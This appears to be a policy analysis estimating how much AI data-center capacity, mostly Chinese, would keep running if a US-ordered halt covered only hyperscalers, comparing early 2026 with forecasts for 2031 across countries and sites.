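A halt ordered through the hyperscalers would leave two blocks of foreign capacity running: nearly everything in China, and whatever the hyperscalers do not control in other foreign countries. If *s* is the hyperscalers' share of the capacity in those other countries, then:

capacity outside the halt = China + (1 − *s*) × all other foreign capacity

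No published source makes this calculation. The results below are original arithmetic on published figures that measure slightly different things.

The inputs for early 2026 are a world total of about 30 gigawatts, a Chinese share of 11.5 percent and a share of 18 percent for other foreign countries. For 2031, Europe 2031 forecasts a world total of about 373 gigawatts, with 15 percent in China, just above 5 percent in Europe and 11 percent in the remaining foreign countries. China would have 56 gigawatts and the other foreign countries would have 62, including 21 in Europe. With *s* at 60 percent, the amount outside the halt would be 56 + 0.4 × 62, or about 81 gigawatts.

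| Hyperscalers' share (*s*) | Outside the halt, early 2026 | Share of world total | Outside the halt, 2031 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7 GW | 22% | 93 GW | 25% |
| 60% | 6 GW | 19% | 81 GW | 22% |
| 80% | 5 GW | 15% | 68 GW | 18% |

The sales and customs data suggest that *s* is now between 39 and 61 percent for chips the hyperscalers own, so the first two rows are more likely for 2026. The third row would fit if American companies build most of the new capacity abroad.

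Even the lowest figure for capacity outside a halt in 2031 is more than twice what the whole world had in early 2026. World capacity grows about twelvefold in the forecast, so more than 8 percent of the 2031 total would exceed the world's entire capacity five years earlier. China alone would have more than that 8 percent, even if the hyperscalers owned every chip in every other foreign country. Developers trained and ran all the AI models of early 2026 on 30 gigawatts or less, so a halt in 2031 could switch off three-quarters of the world's capacity and still leave enough to repeat that work.

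### Mixed units

The 30 gigawatts and China's 11.5 percent measure electric power, while the 18 percent for other foreign countries measures computing capacity and comes from customs records. The 11.5 percent is also based on the nationality of the chips' owners, and the 18 percent on the chips' location.

This makes little difference for early 2026. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, with roughly 2 million in China and 3.6 million in other foreign countries. The amount outside the halt would be 4.2 million (21 percent of the total), 3.4 million (17 percent) or 2.7 million (14 percent). Even the lowest figure is well above the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

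The choice of units matters more for 2031, because most of the capacity outside a halt would be Chinese. On current figures, a megawatt of Chinese-owned capacity provides only about 40 percent as much computing as a megawatt elsewhere. If that were still true in 2031, China's 56 gigawatts would provide as much computing as 22 gigawatts elsewhere, and the three results would fall to 60, 47 and 35 gigawatts, all still above 30.

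However, a comparison in gigawatts probably understates how much computing capacity would stay outside a halt in 2031, because better chips do more computing per gigawatt. The world averaged about 0.67 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects 2.02 million at that site in early 2028, with one gigawatt of power for the computing equipment. Even after adding power for cooling, that is more than twice the 2026 average.

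### Where the 373 gigawatts come from

Europe 2031 started from the work of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2025 that group predicted 435 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier Europe 2031 draft cites a newer AI Futures estimate of 300 gigawatts by 2030, almost a third lower after little more than a year. The draft extends that estimate to 373 gigawatts by 2031 using a logistic curve, on which growth slows as the total nears a ceiling.

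The forecast assumes that growth slows from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 also checks the total against the expected supply of these machines. It expects about 700 of them by 2031, which could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onward. If half of that capacity went to AI, it would come to 390 to 430 gigawatts, which Europe 2031 calls a "conservative upper bound".

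Half looks too high for AI's share of EUV work. Enverus, an energy data company, estimates that the share was 20 to 25 percent in 2025 and expects about 30 percent by 2030. If AI had 30 percent throughout, the same machines would produce enough chips for 234 to 261 gigawatts. Adding the 30 gigawatts already installed gives at most 291, about a fifth below the forecast of 373, and some of today's chips will have been retired by then. The EUV check therefore supports a total somewhat under 300 gigawatts better than it supports the forecast. With that lower total, the lowest result for capacity outside the halt would be around 50 gigawatts instead of 68.

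### Rival forecasts

If *s* is 80 percent, capacity outside the halt in 2031 would exceed the early-2026 world total as long as the world has at least 164 gigawatts by then. This would be true even if the forecast were too high by half.

Enverus also forecasts that AI chip production will grow from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. These figures appear to be yearly output, measured by the power the chips themselves draw. If production grows smoothly, the chips made from 2026 to 2030 would draw about 63 gigawatts. Whole sites draw roughly twice the power of their chips, so the world total would be around 155 gigawatts at the end of 2030 and 205 a year later. On those totals, 38 to 51 gigawatts would stay outside a halt. If the Enverus figures already include the rest of the site, the total would be under 120 gigawatts and the comparison would narrowly fail in all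 three scenarios.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects much slower growth. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by all data centers will roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that use by AI-focused data centers will triple. Europe 2031's path is hard to reconcile with that projection, because 300 gigawatts of AI capacity running at 60 percent would consume almost 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, far more than the IEA expects from all data centers. If AI capacity only tripled, to about 90 gigawatts, roughly 16 to 22 gigawatts would stay outside a halt in 2030, less than the world's total AI capacity in early 2026.

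At 2.2 times a year, capacity triples in about 17 months, so the world would reach 90 gigawatts in the spring of 2027, and growth would then have to stop almost completely to match the IEA's outlook. Recent data do not yet show such an abrupt slowdown, as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. In late November 2026, the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks had 20.4 gigawatts of total capacity, two-thirds of the estimate for the entire world at the start of the year. Still, the IEA's concern about bottlenecks is reasonable, and a 2031 total between 200 and 300 gigawatts seems at least as likely to me as 373.

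The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Europe 2031 about location. According to the draft, the project puts 87 percent of the world's AI capacity in the United States in 2026, 11 percent in China and about 2 percent everywhere else. By 2030 the United States would have 84 percent and China 16 percent, so *s* would apply to almost no capacity. Of a total of 373 gigawatts, about 60 would stay outside a halt, all of it Chinese. But the 2 percent figure conflicts with the customs data, and Europe 2031 was right to reject it.

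### China's 15 percent

China accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the capacity outside the halt in 2031, but its 15 percent share is the least well-supported input. That figure comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, and nobody seems able to check it by adding up planned sites. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 because there was too little information.

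Chip production offers a partial check on whether China could reach 56 gigawatts, which would require adding more than 10 gigawatts a year on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Horinger data center at about 112,000 Ascend chips and 170 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need around 3 gigawatts with cooling.

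That would take several times Huawei's present output, large imports from Nvidia, or a combination of the two. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce, so chips are the constraint. The 15 percent figure looks high because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply.

If China had only 5 percent in 2031 and the United States took the difference, the amount outside the halt would be 56, 43 or 31 gigawatts. The lowest figure would barely exceed the early-2026 world total. The result would also depend much more on who owns the chips in foreign countries other than China.

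### From announcements to working sites

Europe 2031 assumes that companies and governments will build most of the European projects they have announced. On that basis, Europe's capacity would grow from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031. Its share of the world total would peak at 8 percent in 2028 and then fall, perhaps because few developers announce projects more than three years ahead.

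A few announcements can change this forecast a lot. The draft had a little over 17 gigawatts in Europe by 2031, with 24 percent of it in France. The published version has almost 21, with 37 percent in France. France's total rose from about 4 gigawatts to nearly 8, which accounts for the whole European increase.

The forecast of 41 gigawatts for other foreign countries, 11 percent of the 373-gigawatt total, depends on projects that nobody has announced. The gigawatt-scale plans that Europe 2031 lists for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 gigawatts, and at least two of them are only memorandums of understanding. Much of the remaining 17 gigawatts would have to come from sites of a few hundred megawatts in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan.

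Building times limit how much can still open by then. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a major operator takes to get its first chips running after announcing a project or starting construction. They assumed that filling a 100-megawatt site takes another year. The last two columns of the table are based on those figures.

| Country | Time to first running chips | Time to full operation | Latest start for full operation by the end of 2030 |
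|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | 34 months | February 2028 |
| United States | 24 months | 36 months | December 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 46 months | February 2027 |
| India, grid power only | 39 months | 51 months | September 2026 |
| South Korea | 40 months | 52 months | August 2026 |
| Germany | 42 months | 54 months | June 2026 |

A typical German or South Korean project announced now would not be fully running by the end of 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates outside the United States, and their UAE estimate does not account for the war with Iran, which they think could add between six months and a year.

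Build times also depend on when the count starts. One count gives about three and a half years for projects in Mumbai and Chennai by the data center company Colt, but Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a data center there. Sites with their own gas turbines can start sooner. The first phase of Stargate Abilene took 13 months.

Slow construction abroad would help a halt less than one might expect. Europe 2031 points out that the world's total capacity depends on how many chips the industry can make, not where they are installed. If half of the 62 gigawatts planned outside the United States and China never opened, most of those chips would probably go to American sites. Capacity outside the halt would fall to 75, 68 or 62 gigawatts, most of it still Chinese.

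Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious future in which Europe's share of world capacity rises to 15 percent, mainly as the United States' share falls. With *s* at 60 percent, about 88 gigawatts would be outside the halt. But if Europe tripled its share to gain independence, it would presumably want European owners, which would lower *s*. With *s* at 40 percent, about 107 gigawatts would be outside.

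### Two kinds of campus in India

Europe 2031 lists about 5 gigawatts of announced projects in India, and the country's total could end up mostly inside or mostly outside a halt.

| Project | Size | Builder or operator | User | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visakhapatnam campus | 1 GW | Google and the Indian conglomerate Adani | Presumably Google | Announced |
| Meta's data center at Jamnagar | 168 MW, with an option to expand | Reliance | Meta | Announced June 2026, due within two years |
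| Rest of Reliance's Jamnagar plan | About 2.8 GW | Reliance | Not settled | Planned |
| Digital Connexion, Andhra Pradesh | 1 GW | Digital Connexion | Not settled | Memorandum of understanding |

Google's campus at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, is the simplest case. Adani is a partner in the construction, but Google normally installs and runs its own chips. If it does so there, the capacity is hyperscaler-owned and a halt would cover it.

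Reliance Industries, India's largest conglomerate, owns a giant refinery in Jamnagar, on the country's west coast. Data Center Knowledge's *India's Reliance Is Building Massive 3GW Data Center* cites a January 2025 Bloomberg report that the company plans a 3-gigawatt data center there. Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said the company would power its data centers entirely with its own green energy. Reliance would then control the land, the building and the electricity, much as G42 does in Abu Dhabi.

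The best-documented part of the Jamnagar plan is a 168-megawatt data centre with an American tenant, Meta. Dey (2026), in *Reliance to Develop 168 MW Data Centre for Meta in Jamnagar, Gujarat*, reports that Reliance will build it to Meta's requirements and Meta will take a long-term lease. Dhanam's *Reliance, Meta to build India’s first dedicated AI data centre in Jamnagar* adds that Reliance will also operate it. Neither account makes clear who will own the chips. The building is designed for one tenant, which suggests that Meta will bring its own chips, and a halt would then cover them. If Reliance owns them, the arrangement is closer to Microsoft's at Narvik, and Reliance could look for another customer.

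Suppose Meta owns its chips and its site is part of the 3-gigawatt plan. The hyperscalers would own 23 percent of the Indian total if all four projects open and nobody else at Jamnagar or Digital Connexion's campus is a hyperscaler. Their share would be 80 percent if Reliance leases all of Jamnagar to hyperscalers that bring their own chips. It would be 100 percent if only Google's campus and Meta's data center open, and about 4 percent if Google's campus fails while the others go ahead.

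Even the difference between 23 and 80 percent would change *s* for all foreign countries outside China by less than five percentage points, or about 3 gigawatts in 2031. Several large countries would have to make similar choices to move *s* from 40 to 80 percent.

The smaller project may well open first. Reliance has promised to deliver Meta's site by mid-2028. That is much faster than the 39 months Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect for an Indian site on grid power, though Reliance's own power supply could help. If President Trump's threatened tax applied only to American companies that build data centers abroad, it could also favor this kind of deal, because Reliance is building the site.

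### Sites large enough for frontier training

Very little of the capacity outside a halt is concentrated enough to train a frontier model today. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the computing capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The five largest sites in late November 2026 were all in the United States, and each had at least 769,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the largest of them and for foreign sites.

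| Site | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Projected | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,475,000 | | SpaceX |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | | Unknown |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | about 130,000 | | Alibaba |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | | Oracle |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 141,000 | Huawei |
| Huawei Wuhu, China | 53,000 | 151,000 | Probably Huawei |
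| Start Campus, Sines, Portugal | about 32,000 | about 470,000 in late 2027 | Nscale |
| Stargate UAE | 0 | 2,021,000 in early 2028 | Probably G42 |

The Malaysian site is the important exception. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, its capacity doubled in 2026 to 584,000 H100-equivalents on 473 megawatts. Epoch AI inferred the chip types, and its estimate for the last four buildings relies on spring satellite images and an assumption about how long the work would take. If the estimate is right, Nusajaya is larger than Amazon's Project Rainier campus was at the end of 2025. The world's largest site passed Nusajaya's size only in early 2026, so Nusajaya is well under a year behind it.

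A halt would cover the largest known AI site outside the United States if a hyperscaler owns its chips, but nobody has identified the owner. If a regional cloud company or a Chinese company owns them, the site would keep running, and its users could train a model larger than most of those available in 2025. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* describes a much smaller site across the strait in Indonesia whose owner is known, so a halt would clearly cover at least part of the region's capacity.

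Chinese sites are further behind. Zhangbei reached about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI, but the world's largest site at the time had already passed that size by February 2025. Zhangbei, Horinger, Wuhu and a new site at Ulanqab together have about 312,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Chinese developers could try to link several sites for one training run, but the sites are far apart.

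On present evidence, Nusajaya is the only site that might both stay outside a halt and train something close to a frontier model. Its 473 megawatts, twice its capacity in early 2026, are less than a tenth of the 5 to 7 gigawatts that would have been outside a halt at that time. The rest of that capacity could still run finished models and train smaller ones. Epoch AI's list is incomplete, particularly for smaller sites, but a second site of this size would be hard to hide from satellites.

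By 2028, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi could add to the capacity outside a halt. It would be larger than Colossus 2 is now, though Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at about the same time. Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, so a halt would cover the site only if Oracle operates it, as planned.

Size in gigawatts is only a rough guide for 2031. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* expects the largest American site to have about 2.3 gigawatts for computing in 2028. Europe 2031 lists four plans outside the United States, Europe and China that are at least that large: 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3 each in India and South Korea, and 2.4 in Canada. Together they make up a little over half of the announced total, though the UAE is considering splitting its campus into smaller sites.

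China's government could choose to concentrate the country's capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it can override local opposition and direct capital in ways democracies rarely match. But at Horinger's present efficiency, a Chinese site would need more than 4 gigawatts to match the computing power that Epoch AI projects for one gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. Frontier-scale training outside a halt in 2031 therefore looks quite possible in China, and in a few other countries if their largest projects open. That training would probably use a small fraction of the 68 to 93 gigawatts.

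### A wider order

Washington could order more companies to stop. The table starts with *s* at 50 percent, the middle of the range for chips that hyperscalers own, and adds the rough estimates for neoclouds. It assumes these shares stay the same until 2031.

| Capacity covered by the order | Share of foreign capacity outside China | Outside the halt, early 2026 | Outside the halt, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
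| Chips that hyperscalers own | 50% | 6.2 GW | 87 GW |
| The same, plus chips they rent | about 56% | 5.8 GW | 83 GW |
| The same, plus chips of other American companies | about 60% | 5.6 GW | 81 GW |
| All foreign capacity outside China | 100% | 3.5 GW | 56 GW |

Including rented capacity makes little difference today because neoclouds hold so little abroad. It could matter more at individual sites, such as the one at Sines that Microsoft rents from Nscale. Any effect lasts only while the owners leave the chips idle.

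The allowance for other American companies is about four percentage points, half of it for CoreWeave. It could be too low by 2031 if SpaceX builds with Humain in Saudi Arabia or if OpenAI and Anthropic buy more chips of their own. An order to American AI developers would also stop their own work on foreign-owned machines, such as OpenAI's work at Stargate UAE.

Extending the order beyond the five hyperscalers would make a much bigger difference inside the United States than abroad. Other companies probably own 2.4 to 3.6 gigawatts of capacity on American soil, or 8 to 12 percent of the world total, including Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. An order to the hyperscalers alone would leave that capacity running, in addition to the foreign capacity in the table. Officials could cover the American sites with a domestic order.

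No order to American cloud companies would reduce the capacity outside a halt in 2031 below China's 56 gigawatts. To reduce it further, the United States would need an agreement with Beijing or a way to limit the chips China obtains.

### New chips and chips already installed

Almost all advanced AI chips outside China have American designs, and the companies that make them depend on a few suppliers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Nvidia, TSMC (which manufactures chips) and ASML (the Dutch company that builds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines). The US government can refuse licenses for new chips, which gives it a great deal of influence over capacity that has not been built yet.

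With *s* at 60 percent, foreign owners outside China would have about 25 gigawatts beyond the reach of a halt in 2031, up from about 2 in early 2026. If their capacity grows at the world's rate of 2.2 times a year, they will have nearly 5 by the end of 2026. If Washington then stopped all sales to them and enforced the ban perfectly, the total capacity outside the halt in 2031 would be about 61 gigawatts instead of 81, even if every installed chip lasted until then. Either hyperscalers would have built the other 20 gigawatts or nobody would have.

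A ban imposed in 2031, at the same time as the halt, would not remove any of those 20 gigawatts, because installed chips need electricity, cooling and working software but usually nothing more from Nvidia.

The installed chips would lose value slowly as they aged. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, and their model assumes four. Companies do this mostly for commercial reasons, because a newer chip earns more from the same electricity. During a halt, owners would have much less reason to retire old chips, since the hyperscalers' newer ones would be idle and anyone still selling computing power could charge more for it. Failures would gradually reduce the total, though owners could use parts from some machines to repair others. A halt of a year or two would probably end before a lack of new chips had much reduced the capacity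 outside it.
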